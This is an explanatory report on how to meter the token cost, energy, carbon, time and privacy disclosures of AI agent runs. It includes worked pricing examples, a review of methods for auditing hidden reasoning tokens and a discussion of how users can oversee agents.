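# Metering the cost, carbon, time and privacy risk of AI agents, and whether users can oversee them

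## What an agent run uses up, and what it means to oversee one

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files, and reading the results. A run is everything the agent does from a user's single instruction, such as "fix the failing tests" or "buy tickets for the museums in town", to the final result. A run costs money, uses electricity, takes time and often passes some of the user's personal data to other parties. A meter is any display of what a run has used or is likely to use. Oversight means that the user finds the agent's mistakes and corrects or stops them. Metering and oversight both depend on how a run works, because most of its consumption and many of its mistakes occur in steps the user never sees.

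### The loop and the growing context

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's instruction, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. Each prompt sent to the model is one call. The model returns either a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the cycle. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

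Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a small example in the documentation of its agent toolkit. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. After the first call to the model, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. After the second, it reads the code and the test file. After the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, the model reports the fix. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says a single user message could lead to hundreds.

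Codex keeps nothing on the server between calls, so each call has to include the whole history: the instructions, the earlier tool requests and every result so far. All the text the model receives in a call is its context. Providers measure context and bill in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one.

If the first call has a context of *c* tokens and each later call adds *d* more, the *n*th call has a context of *c* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens, and an agent that makes *n* calls reads *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that makes twice as many calls reads more than twice as much text, even if each call adds the same number of tokens.

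In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the number of tokens used by agents and chatbots. They ran eight models from 2025 as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agent runs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-round coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single-question reasoning task. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the agents read the same material again and again. They also wrote more than a chatbot does.

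Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, which limits this growth. When a run approaches that limit, the software compacts the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A user who wrote "don't spend more than $50" in the first message can't be sure the sentence is still in the context an hour later.

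### Caching, hidden reasoning and subagents

Providers reduce the cost of re-reading with caching. Each prompt in a run begins with the whole previous prompt, so the provider can store its processing of that shared beginning and reuse it. It bills the reused tokens, called cached tokens, at a discount. The match has to be exact, and Bolin lists changes that break it in Codex, such as switching the model or the set of available tools partway through a run. Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the stored copy also expires after five minutes without use, so an agent that waits ten minutes for its user to approve an action has to process its entire context again.

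Bolin writes that with caching, the work of running the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. That is true of the first processing of the text, which takes the most computation. But Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* that the model still consults the stored entries for every new token it generates, and that this work increases with the length of the context. They compare it to rereading one's own notes, which takes less effort than a first reading but still takes some.

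Part of what a model writes never reaches the user either. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and providers bill this reasoning as output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the user would see about a seventh of the output they paid for. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers can get at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. The charge is the same whether developers receive a summary or no text.

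An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and context. The subagent may search through a hundred files and return one paragraph. This keeps the main context short, but the subagent's calls also count toward the user's limits. Vartziotis and colleagues found private transcripts for 106 delegated tasks and counted an average of 12.6 calls per task, while the main record contained the usage of only the last call in each. Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" let Claude write a script that directs many subagents at once in the background, for jobs such as migrating 500 files, so one sentence from a user can lead to thousands of calls.

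### An example run

Vartziotis and colleagues recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the summer of 2026. The record covers 42 sessions and nearly a billion tokens. The call closest to its medians had 804 fresh tokens (text the model had to process anew), 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. The later calculations use an example run of 40 such calls.

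| Token class | Per call | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 804 | 32,160 |
| Cached | 153,355 | 6,134,200 |
| Output | 389 | 15,560 |

The run uses about 32,000 new input tokens, 6.1 million tokens re-read from cache, and 16,000 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Re-read tokens make up more than 99% of the total.

A run of forty calls is long for this engineer, whose 746 requests took 3,723 calls, or about five each. Most of the large context came from earlier tasks in the same session. The cached text per call grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task. If every task had started in a new session, the agent would have read 76% fewer cached tokens, although it would probably have needed extra calls to recover lost information.

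The example simplifies by holding the context constant for 40 calls. If each call's 804 fresh tokens stayed in the context, it would grow by about a fifth over the run, and the cached total would be 6.8 million tokens instead of 6.1 million. Using a median call distorts the estimate more. A few calls include very large files or occur after the cache has lapsed, and they pull the averages far above the medians. The average call in the record had about 13,000 fresh tokens, 253,000 cached and 970 output, so 40 average calls would involve 16 times as much fresh text as the example run. The example describes a long stretch of ordinary steps, and a real run that opens a few big files will use more tokens.

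### Four quantities, counted or estimated

A meter can show money, energy and carbon, time, and disclosures. These differ in how much anyone actually knows about them.

Of cost, carbon, time and privacy risk, cost comes closest to being counted directly. The provider counts the tokens in each call, reports them once the request is complete, and calculates the charge from those counts and a price list. The figure on the user's screen may still be only an estimate of that charge. Claude Code calculates its dollar figure locally at standard prices, so the figure leaves out any discount and can differ from the bill. It is unrelated to what a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays. The cost of the example run depends on the model and on how the provider prices each class of token.

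Energy and carbon figures are both estimates, because users of commercial models can't measure how much electricity the provider's hardware uses. Vartziotis and colleagues had exact token counts and timestamps, but still had to model the energy from assumptions about the model's size and the chips' behavior. Estimating carbon requires a further assumption about location, since emissions depend on the local electricity grid and the records don't show where the provider ran the calls. For a run like the example, the choice of method affects the estimate more than the precision of the token counts does.

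An agent's running time is the simplest of these to measure. A clock records it exactly, though a forecast of it is still an estimate. The user's time is harder to measure. Software can log when a question appeared and when the user answered it, but not how much of that interval the user spent on the question.

An agent makes one disclosure each time it sends a piece of the user's data to a recipient. If it enters a home address on a museum's site and then on a payment company's site, it has made two disclosures. Software that handles all of the agent's outgoing messages can count them, but it has to classify which ones contain personal data, so the disclosure count is subject to classification errors. The software also can't detect what recipients do with the data afterwards.

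### Before, during and after the run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Users can take part at each stage of a run, as the museum errand illustrates.

Before the run, the user can edit the agent's plan, for instance to make it buy from the museums' official websites instead of resellers. Other software lets the user set limits. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, accepts a maximum number of calls or dollars and rules about which tools the agent may use without asking. Changes are easiest at this stage because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong.

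During the run, the user can watch, take over the browser when the agent gets stuck, and answer permission prompts. A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. Refusing an action doesn't necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another way.

After the run, the user can check the final answer against the trace, the record of the agent's steps. In Magentic-UI, the trace includes descriptions of the actions, summaries and screenshots. The user can then rewrite bad code or discard a wrong answer, but can't take back an address that the agent has given to a stranger, or recover the electricity used and the money spent on tokens. Bai and colleagues note that users learn the final cost only when the task has finished, and owe it even if the agent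 failed. Review after the run therefore protects the quality of the work far better than it protects the user's money or privacy. Protecting those requires a limit set in advance or an interruption in time.

### What oversight requires

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that people must find and define a problem before they can correct an agent. Buttons for editing, approving and stopping therefore don't give a user control by themselves. Suppose the agent has picked museum tickets for the wrong day. The user first has to notice the date. This may well be a silent error, one that causes no failed test or error message, since the booking site will sell a Tuesday ticket even if the user wanted Saturday. The user then has to work out whether the agent misread the request or chose Tuesday because the museum is closed on Saturday, since each calls for a different correction. The user has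 to do all of this before the payment goes through.

Oversight is also limited by the effort it takes. If checking the tickets takes longer than buying them would have, the user has gained nothing by delegating. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that when records are cumbersome, people either check less or spend more time checking than the task itself would have taken. The example run's 32,000 fresh tokens are roughly the length of a novella, and much of that is likely to be program output. Few people would read it to confirm a small change to a piece of software.

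These requirements conflict. A fuller record gives the user more chances to notice a mistake but takes longer to read. More permission prompts give the user more opportunities to act in time, but they also cause more interruptions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, accept that checking every action is unnecessary and burdensome, and describe good oversight as recognizing when a closer look is needed and taking it at the right moment. This is a sensible aim for an interface, but a demanding one, because users must sense trouble before they have examined the work.

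Dissanayake and colleagues also distinguish three meanings of "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is the user's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work, which the researchers measure by asking people to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. *Behavioral oversight* is the visible actions a user takes to find evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as inspecting code, going back to the requirements or running an extra test. *Effective oversight* is whether the user found the mistake and dealt with it.

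Effective oversight is the hardest of these to observe in ordinary use. Software can log clicks, and users can report their confidence in a survey, but scoring effective oversight requires knowing that there was a mistake to catch. Researchers solve this by planting one. A company that looks only at its own usage logs can see how often its users approved an action, but usually can't tell how often they were right to approve it.

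## Counting tokens, pricing them and checking the bill

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate most of an agent's bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. An agent's tokens fall into four categories. Uncached input is new text that the provider doesn't store. Cache writes are new text that the provider stores for later calls. Cache reads are stored text that a later call reuses. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning the user never sees.

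If *U*, *W*, *R* and *O* are the numbers of tokens in these categories, and *u*, *w*, *r* and *o* are the prices per token, the charge for a run is:

*uU* + *wW* + *rR* + *oO*

The "fresh" tokens in the example run of 40 calls are uncached input plus cache writes. In the ten-week record that Vartziotis and colleagues analyzed, cache writes made up 99.7% of fresh tokens, so pricing all of them as cache writes causes almost no error.

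### What the example run costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2's rates per million tokens as $8 for uncached input, $10 for writes to the five-minute cache, $0.20 for cache reads and $40 for output.

| Token class | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 32,160 | $10.00 | $0.32 |
| Cache reads | 6,134,200 | $0.20 | $1.23 |
| Output | 15,560 | $40.00 | $0.62 |
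| Total | 6,181,920 | | $2.17 |

Cache reads account for 57% of the cost, even though a cached token costs only a fortieth as much as an ordinary input token. Output makes up a quarter of 1% of the tokens but 29% of the cost. An output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one, so a meter that shows only a single token total gives a poor idea of the money spent.

Without caching, the provider would charge the full input price each time the agent re-read its context, and the run would cost about $50. If the stored copy expires while the user considers a permission prompt, the next call writes all 153,355 tokens of context at $10 per million instead of reading them at $0.20 per million. This adds $1.50 to a $2.17 run. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at $16 per million tokens written. Storing the same context for an hour costs 92 cents more than storing it for five minutes, which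 is less than the $1.50 added by a single expiry.

The same token counts result in quite different bills on other models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2 for input, output and the shortest cache writes, but GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input costs twice as much. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the older Claude Fable 5, whose cache reads cost a tenth of its input price.

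| Model | Cache writes | Cache reads | Output | Total | Share from cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.16 | $1.23 | $0.31 | $1.70 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.32 | $1.23 | $0.62 | $2.17 | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.32 | $2.45 | $0.62 | $3.40 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.40 | $6.13 | $0.78 | $7.31 | 84% |

Prices can also depend on the length of the prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token for any call whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that threshold. Every prompt in the example run exceeds it, so the run would cost 37 cents on Haiku 5.5 instead of 7 cents at the lower rate.

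These comparisons hold the token counts fixed, but switching models would change them. Another model would take different steps and might use a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the tokenizer in its newer models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. The median call behind the example came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which uses the older tokenizer. The run costs $2.19 at Sonnet 4.6's prices, very slightly more than at Fable 5.2's, but with 30% more tokens it would cost about $2.82 on Fable 5.2.

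### When new text costs more than re-reading

Cache reads are the largest cost in the example run, but not in the ten-week record. At Fable 5.2's prices, the main conversations in that record would cost $817, with 59% going to cache writes, 23% to cache reads and 18% to output. The difference comes from the few calls with very large files or a lapsed cache. They raise the cost of 40 average calls to $8.78, four times the cost of the example run.

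The discount on cache reads matters just as much. At Fable 5's prices, cache reads would be 54% of the cost of the same record. Anthropic then cut its price for cache reads from 10% of the input price on Fable 5 to 2.5% on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. At the newer prices, a user trying to save money gains less than before from trimming old context, and more from keeping the cache from expiring and keeping huge files out of the conversation.

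Bai and colleagues analyzed runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model with the older 10% rate, and found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because their published formula may count cache writes twice. It defines uncached input as all input minus cache reads, then adds cache writes as a separate charge, even though "all input" may already include them. Double counting would overstate the cost of new text, so correcting it would still leave cache reads as the largest cost.

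They also followed one run call by call. The cost of re-reading rose slowly and steadily as the context grew. The expensive calls were the ones where the agent opened new files, ran tests, wrote scripts or summarized its work.

New text costs money when it arrives and again in every later call. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page contains about 25,000 tokens. If an agent on Fable 5.2 fetches one in the tenth of 40 calls, storing it costs 25 cents and re-reading it in the remaining 30 calls costs another 15 cents. Anthropic doesn't charge for its fetching tool, so this cost would appear only in the token counts.

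### The same task at a different price

The example run has one price only because its token counts are fixed, whereas the counts change when a user repeats a real task. Bai and colleagues had each agent attempt every coding task four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

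Token use varied between runs even though the instructions and code were identical. Models generate text partly at random, and a difference early in a run can lead the agent to open different files, which then stay in its context. The tasks with the highest average token use also varied the most from run to run. The cost of one run is therefore a weak guide to the cost of the next, and the agents' own predictions weren't reliable either.

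Spending more did not raise the success rate much. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and compared how often each rank succeeded. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

Task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same task. But failure may cause the high cost, since an agent that misunderstands the problem early will use more tokens trying to recover. A large bill is therefore not a sign of careful work, though the finding doesn't show that stopping expensive runs early would make agents succeed more often.

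Token use also varied widely between models. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. The models ranked in roughly the same order of token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences.

On another 100 tasks, every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on these than on the tasks they all solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than half a million more, and Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize an unsolvable task and stop.

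Since users pay for failed runs too, a finished task costs more on average than a single run. If runs cost *c* on average, including failures, and each succeeds with probability *p*, a user who retries until one succeeds will spend *c*/*p* on average. At $2.17 per run and a 70% success rate, that is $3.10. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover tasks the model can't do at all, on which a user could keep spending indefinitely without getting a result.

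The twofold difference is a reasonable first guess for how much repeated runs of a coding task might vary, but the figure isn't fixed. All eight models date from 2025, and newer models may waste fewer tokens or vary less.

### How usage records mislead

A meter needs the right counts as well as the right prices, and an agent's own records can be misleading. Claude Code's main record includes only the last call of each subagent. For the engineer whose work Vartziotis and colleagues studied, a meter that relied on this record would have counted about a tenth of the delegated tokens. Including every subagent call, 104 of them from 17 background tasks, raised the engineer's total from 3,829 requests to 5,161.

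The provider records every call and charges for all of them, so the user of such a meter would see a lower figure on the screen than on the invoice. This engineer delegated only 123 tasks in ten weeks, and the gap would matter far more in a run built around delegation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. If a thousand subagents each made as many calls as the ones in this record, the main conversation would contain usage figures for 1,000 of roughly 12,600 calls.

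Token counts can also be too high. Claude Code splits a response into several transcript entries and repeats the response's token counts in each. When a user resumes an old session, the new transcript begins with a copy of the old one. Adding up every entry would count the same tokens several times, so Vartziotis and colleagues had to remove the duplicates before calculating anything.

Another source of error is that Anthropic and OpenAI define input tokens differently, so a meter written for one provider's usage data will give wrong figures for the other's. Anthropic's field for input tokens covers only uncached input, which was 0.017% of the tokens in the ten-week record. A meter that added this field to the output field would include 0.38% of the tokens and, at Fable 5.2's prices, 18% of the cost. OpenAI's input total includes cached tokens, which Bai and colleagues subtracted to find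 the uncached part.

### Charges outside the token count

Some of the cost of a run doesn't appear in the token counts. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches, and the results add input tokens. OpenAI also charges between 3 cents and $1.92, depending on memory, for each 20-minute session in a container, an isolated environment where an agent can run programs. On Anthropic's hosted agent service, a session costs 8 cents for each hour the agent is running, but nothing while it waits for the user.

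Other options multiply the token prices. Anthropic charges double for the fast mode of Fable 5.2, which would raise the cost of the example run to $4.34. It charges 10% more to run the model only in the United States. A full formula therefore applies these multipliers to the token charge and then adds tool fees.

An agent's purchases can far exceed all of these amounts. Two museum tickets at $25 each cost as much as 23 example runs. If the agent buys them for the wrong day, the user has lost $50, though the meter may correctly show only about $2 of tokens. An agent that rents a server and fails to shut it down can also leave the user with charges that continue after the run ends. The model's provider has no information about such spending, and its price list doesn't cover it, so the software has to record it where the agent pays.

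Token charges can be modest for one engineer. The $817 for the ten-week record comes to about $16 per working day, excluding the subagents. By contrast, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is about 150 times the engineer's daily charge, or enough for 700 example runs a day on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the figure measures the volume of use better than it measures the company's spending. For an outside customer with the same usage, a 10% billing error would cost $240 per researcher per day.

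### What a user can recount

Even if the meter matches the invoice exactly, both depend on token counts that the provider supplied. A user can check some of these counts. Agent software that runs on the user's own computer can keep a copy of everything it sends and receives, so the user can count the calls, run the visible text through a tokenizer and recalculate the charge.

The caching discount can also be checked. If a prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the agent sends it before the stored copy expires, nearly all of the previous prompt should appear on the bill as cache reads. The record of prompts and the times they were sent is enough to identify calls where this didn't happen.

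Recounting the tokens on a bill requires the right tokenizer. The one for Anthropic's older models would give a count nearly a quarter too low for the newer ones, so an accurate bill would look inflated. Anthropic offers a service that counts the tokens in a prompt, but checking a bill against it only compares one of the company's figures with another.

Users cannot include hidden reasoning tokens when they recount their usage. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token in four OpenAI models of the time.

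A provider that doubled its count of reasoning tokens could nearly double the bill for a single question. The same overcount would raise an agent's bill by a smaller proportion, because so much of that bill is for input. If a provider reported twice the real output in every call of the example run, the charge would rise from $2.17 to $2.79.

This protection disappears when the provider runs the whole agent on its own servers, because the user can't count the calls, subagents or tool uses. Some of these services charge in credits instead of tokens, which makes it even harder to connect the bill to the work. Sun and colleagues noted that in 2025 the agent service Manus offered 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. Even an accurate token count wouldn't reveal another risk they warn about, that a provider could quietly use a cheaper model or tool than the one the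 customer paid for.

### Two ways to audit hidden reasoning

Providers have commercial reasons to hide a model's reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the token count without revealing the text.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit scheme, also called CoIn, in which the provider commits to a fixed record of the hidden reasoning. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks and converts the blocks and their tokens into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then turns each token's embeddings into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code, called the root, remains. The provider gives the root to an independent auditor.

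If a user disputes the count, the auditor asks the provider for a sample of the embeddings and the hashes needed to recompute the root. If the recomputed root doesn't match the original, the sample doesn't belong to the record the provider committed to. The auditor can therefore check the count without seeing the full reasoning.

Because an intact record can still contain filler, CoIn uses small neural networks to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. By default, the audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. If the sample looks suspicious, the auditor examines more blocks and flags the provider if none of them passes.

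Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding fabricated tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is public. The better version of the scheme detected 94.7% of cases on average when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fabricated. They argue that a provider has little reason to cheat by such a small amount. The gain on a single response would be small, but a 10% overcharge across millions of customers would be worth a great deal.

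The audit can also wrongly flag honest providers. The network that compares blocks with answers correctly cleared 87.9% of unaltered samples. Real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer, and these can resemble filler. To clear itself, a provider that CoIn wrongly flags would have to reveal the original text, which it wanted to avoid. The audit is also possible only if the provider agrees to build the record.

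*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a scheme that requires less from the provider during an audit. PALACE uses a small language model to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the user's prompt and the visible answer. The auditor trains this model on examples with known reasoning lengths. A second, simpler model selects among versions of the first that are adapted to subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. If the provider's count is too far from the prediction, the auditor marks the response as suspicious.

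The prediction has to use the text's content, because length alone is a poor predictor. When Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks on only the lengths of the prompt and answer, at most 29% of the predictions came within 25% of the true count. In one result that Wang and colleagues highlight, 63.8% of PALACE's predictions were within 33% of the true count, while the other methods stayed below 50%.

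That is still too imprecise to settle a dispute about one response. If the model used 3,000 reasoning tokens, any prediction between about 2,000 and 4,000 counts as correct by this standard, and more than a third of predictions fall outside the range. Auditing many responses together helps if the errors cancel out, but not if predictions are consistently too high or too low.

PALACE also needs examples of each commercial model's reasoning, which only the provider can supply. Agents make prediction even harder. Bai and colleagues' runs differed twofold in cost on identical tasks, so a bill twice as high as the last one may be correct.

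### Evidence the provider doesn't control

In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues examined three audit schemes of this kind: CoIn, PALACE and one based on statistical tests. They found that a dishonest provider could over-report token use by a large margin without being detected by any of them. The study doesn't show that any provider does this. Hoque and colleagues trace the weakness to the schemes' shared reliance on evidence from the company being audited. A more accurate detector would still depend on that evidence.

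One of several proposed remedies is attestation by trusted hardware. The provider runs the model, or at least the software that counts the tokens, in a protected part of a chip. The chip then signs a statement of which program ran and what result it produced. An auditor who has inspected the program can check the signature without seeing the user's data or the model's reasoning. Trust in the count then depends on the chip and the inspected program instead of the provider's word.

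Sun and colleagues discuss attestation as a way to verify which model or tool a provider used, and write that it can reduce throughput by less than 3%. But it requires suitable hardware and a common standard for the signed statements. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

An independent auditor can check token counts without a special chip by re-executing the same request on the same model and comparing the counts. Anyone with enough computing power could do this for a model with public weights, but the provider of a closed model would have to give the auditor access to the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The auditor would also need the same software and random choices as the original run, since otherwise the counts could differ by chance even if the provider reported honestly. Each check costs about as much as the original request, so an auditor would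 probably test only a small sample.

Hoque and colleagues also mention cryptographic proofs of inference, in which the provider proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result. Like attestation and re-execution, such a proof could show that the model generated the tokens on the bill, but not that the task needed them. For example, an agent that opens the same file ten times uses tokens each time, and an honest provider will charge for all of them.

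## Estimating energy and carbon

Even when token counts are trusted, a meter has to estimate a run's electricity use from them and then convert the estimate into carbon emissions. The result depends mainly on how the estimation method treats cached tokens. For the example run of 40 calls, two published methods give 28 and 460 watt-hours, enough to power a 1,000-watt microwave oven for under two minutes and almost half an hour, respectively.

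### From tokens to emissions

Rincé and Banse (2025), in *EcoLogits*, describe an open-source tool of the same name that estimates the environmental impact of requests to AI models. Its last steps, which Vartziotis and colleagues also use, follow this formula:

*C* = *G* × *P* × (*E* + *S*) + *M*

*C* is the run's carbon emissions. *E* is the electricity the AI chips use, and *S* is what the rest of the server uses. *P* is the data center's overhead for cooling and power distribution, *G* is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, and *M* is the run's share of the emissions from making the hardware.

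The chips process fresh tokens together in one pass, then write the output one token at a time, reading the stored entries for the whole context each time. With 389 output tokens and a context of about 154,000, the example call involves about 60 million reads of stored entries. The energy for re-reading therefore depends on the context length multiplied by the output length, although providers charge a fixed price per cached token.

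Energy per token also falls when the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), serve many requests at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a machine with two GPUs was 3.2 times as efficient at 16 requests per second as at 1. The GPUs' own sensors missed 41–45% of the machine's electricity use, so an estimate that counts only the GPUs can be far too low.

The rest of the server probably matters less in a large installation. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, puts it at 1.5 of the 12.7 kilowatts that an eight-GPU server draws. Wickham also accounts for idle time, which the formula above leaves out. An idle GPU still draws about 30% of its full power, so energy per token is 30% higher at half load than at full load, and 90% higher at quarter load.

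The overhead *P*, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity entering the data center divided by the electricity that reaches the servers. According to Wickham, Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish values between 1.09 and 1.17. Vartziotis and colleagues assume 1.2 and also try 1.56, an industry average from 2024. Using the highest of these values instead of the lowest raises the estimate by 43%.

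The grid makes a bigger difference. Vartziotis and colleagues use the US average of 0.3844 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Sweden's figure is 0.035 and Poland's is 0.589, about 17 times as high. These are annual averages for everyone on the grid, so they don't account for clean power a provider has bought, and they may not describe the power plants that meet the extra demand from another run.

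Making the hardware adds little to AI's carbon footprint on an average grid. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, estimates that making the servers accounts for 2.8% of the footprint of running a mid-sized model, and building the data center for 1.3%. Hardware's share grows as electricity gets cleaner. In Vartziotis and colleagues' lower estimate, it is under 2% of emissions on the US grid but about 16% on Sweden's.

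Neither EcoLogits nor Vartziotis and colleagues include training in their estimates. Llopis-Garcia spreads the emissions of a model's final training runs over the tokens it later processes. Counting all the research and development behind the model instead would make the total 1.5 to 2.9 times as large.

Users know their token counts and the time of each call, and grid averages are public. Providers of closed models withhold most of the other information needed for an estimate. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists the model's architecture and how the provider runs it among the unknowns. These details include the model's size, the number of requests the chips process together and how much capacity sits idle.

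### Three ways to fill the gaps

EcoLogits estimates GPU energy using measurements of models with public weights. It multiplies the number of output tokens by an energy figure that depends on the model's estimated size. The estimate excludes input tokens, whether fresh or cached.

That is reasonable for a short chat. Llopis-Garcia explains that the benchmark behind EcoLogits divides all the energy of a test request by its output tokens, so the energy per output token already includes processing the test's prompt. But the benchmark mix Llopis-Garcia uses as a reference has only about 1.1 input tokens per output token, while the example call has almost 400.

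Vartziotis and colleagues adapted an earlier energy model to agents. Their version counts the full processing energy for fresh tokens but only the energy of re-reading for cached ones. They calculated the energy for a low and a high guess at each closed model's size and took the geometric mean of the two results as their central estimate.

The earlier model came within 5–27% of measured energy for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. The example call's context is about 300 times as long, and re-reading makes up about 90% of the ten-week estimate. Most of that estimate therefore comes from the part of the model that the measurements didn't test.

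Some evidence supports the general approach. Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models and found that the time per output token grew almost linearly with context length. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports direct energy measurements on a small machine, with contexts of up to 32,672 tokens. Cached calls used more energy as the context grew, but the increase was much slower than for uncached calls.

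Neither experiment establishes how much energy re-reading takes in a large commercial model. Vartziotis and colleagues also recalculated the total using the rate at which a common data-center GPU uses energy to read its memory. Depending on how they interpreted one factor in the calculation, the total fell by 7% or by more than two-thirds. They conclude that their figures are at or toward the high end of the plausible range.

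The third method, CLEER, infers energy from speed. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released it in September 2026 after more than 2,400 test runs on over 20 open models. According to Llopis-Garcia, CLEER matches each closed model to the five most similar open ones. It then uses the closed model's published speed to work out how many requests the provider probably handles at once, and estimates the energy from the open models' measurements. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, which outsiders can't measure, so CLEER starts from Google's published energy figure for it.

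CLEER's advantage is that it uses evidence about each closed model, including its speed, instead of only a guess at its size. But speed is indirect evidence of energy use, because a provider might respond quickly by running an efficient model, which lowers energy per token, or by leaving chips underused, which raises it.

CLEER can't provide a figure for the example run because Sustainable AI Group publishes energy per typical session, not per token. In CLEER's comparisons, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. For the same task, the choice of model could change energy use more than 30-fold.

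### The example run and the ten-week record

Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy used by the example call in four ways. The table shows each estimate multiplied by 40 and converted to carbon at the US average, before hardware emissions.

| Method | Per call | 40 calls | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 0.71 Wh | 28 Wh | 11 g |
| Cache-aware model, re-reading left out | 0.66 Wh | 26 Wh | 10 g |
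| Cache-aware model | 11.5 Wh | 460 Wh | 177 g |
| Cache-aware model, all context treated as fresh | 30.1 Wh | 1,204 Wh | 463 g |

The first two rows have nearly the same values. Cached tokens account for almost all of the 16-fold gap between EcoLogits and the cache-aware model for this call.

The gap is wider for the engineer's full ten-week record of 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% of them read from cache. EcoLogits gives about 10 kWh and 4 kg of carbon, while the cache-aware model gives about 250 kWh and 96 kg. Leaving out the cached tokens would lower the cache-aware estimate to 37 kWh, so those tokens explain most of the 25-fold difference.

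Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for requests with such long cached contexts, so the 25-fold difference between their estimates doesn't show that EcoLogits is wrong by that amount. The cache-aware total ranges from 105 to 585 kWh, depending on the size of the closed models. Vartziotis and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, and no single change made the two estimates agree. Even when they removed all the energy for re-reading, the cache-aware figure was 1.4 times as high as EcoLogits'.

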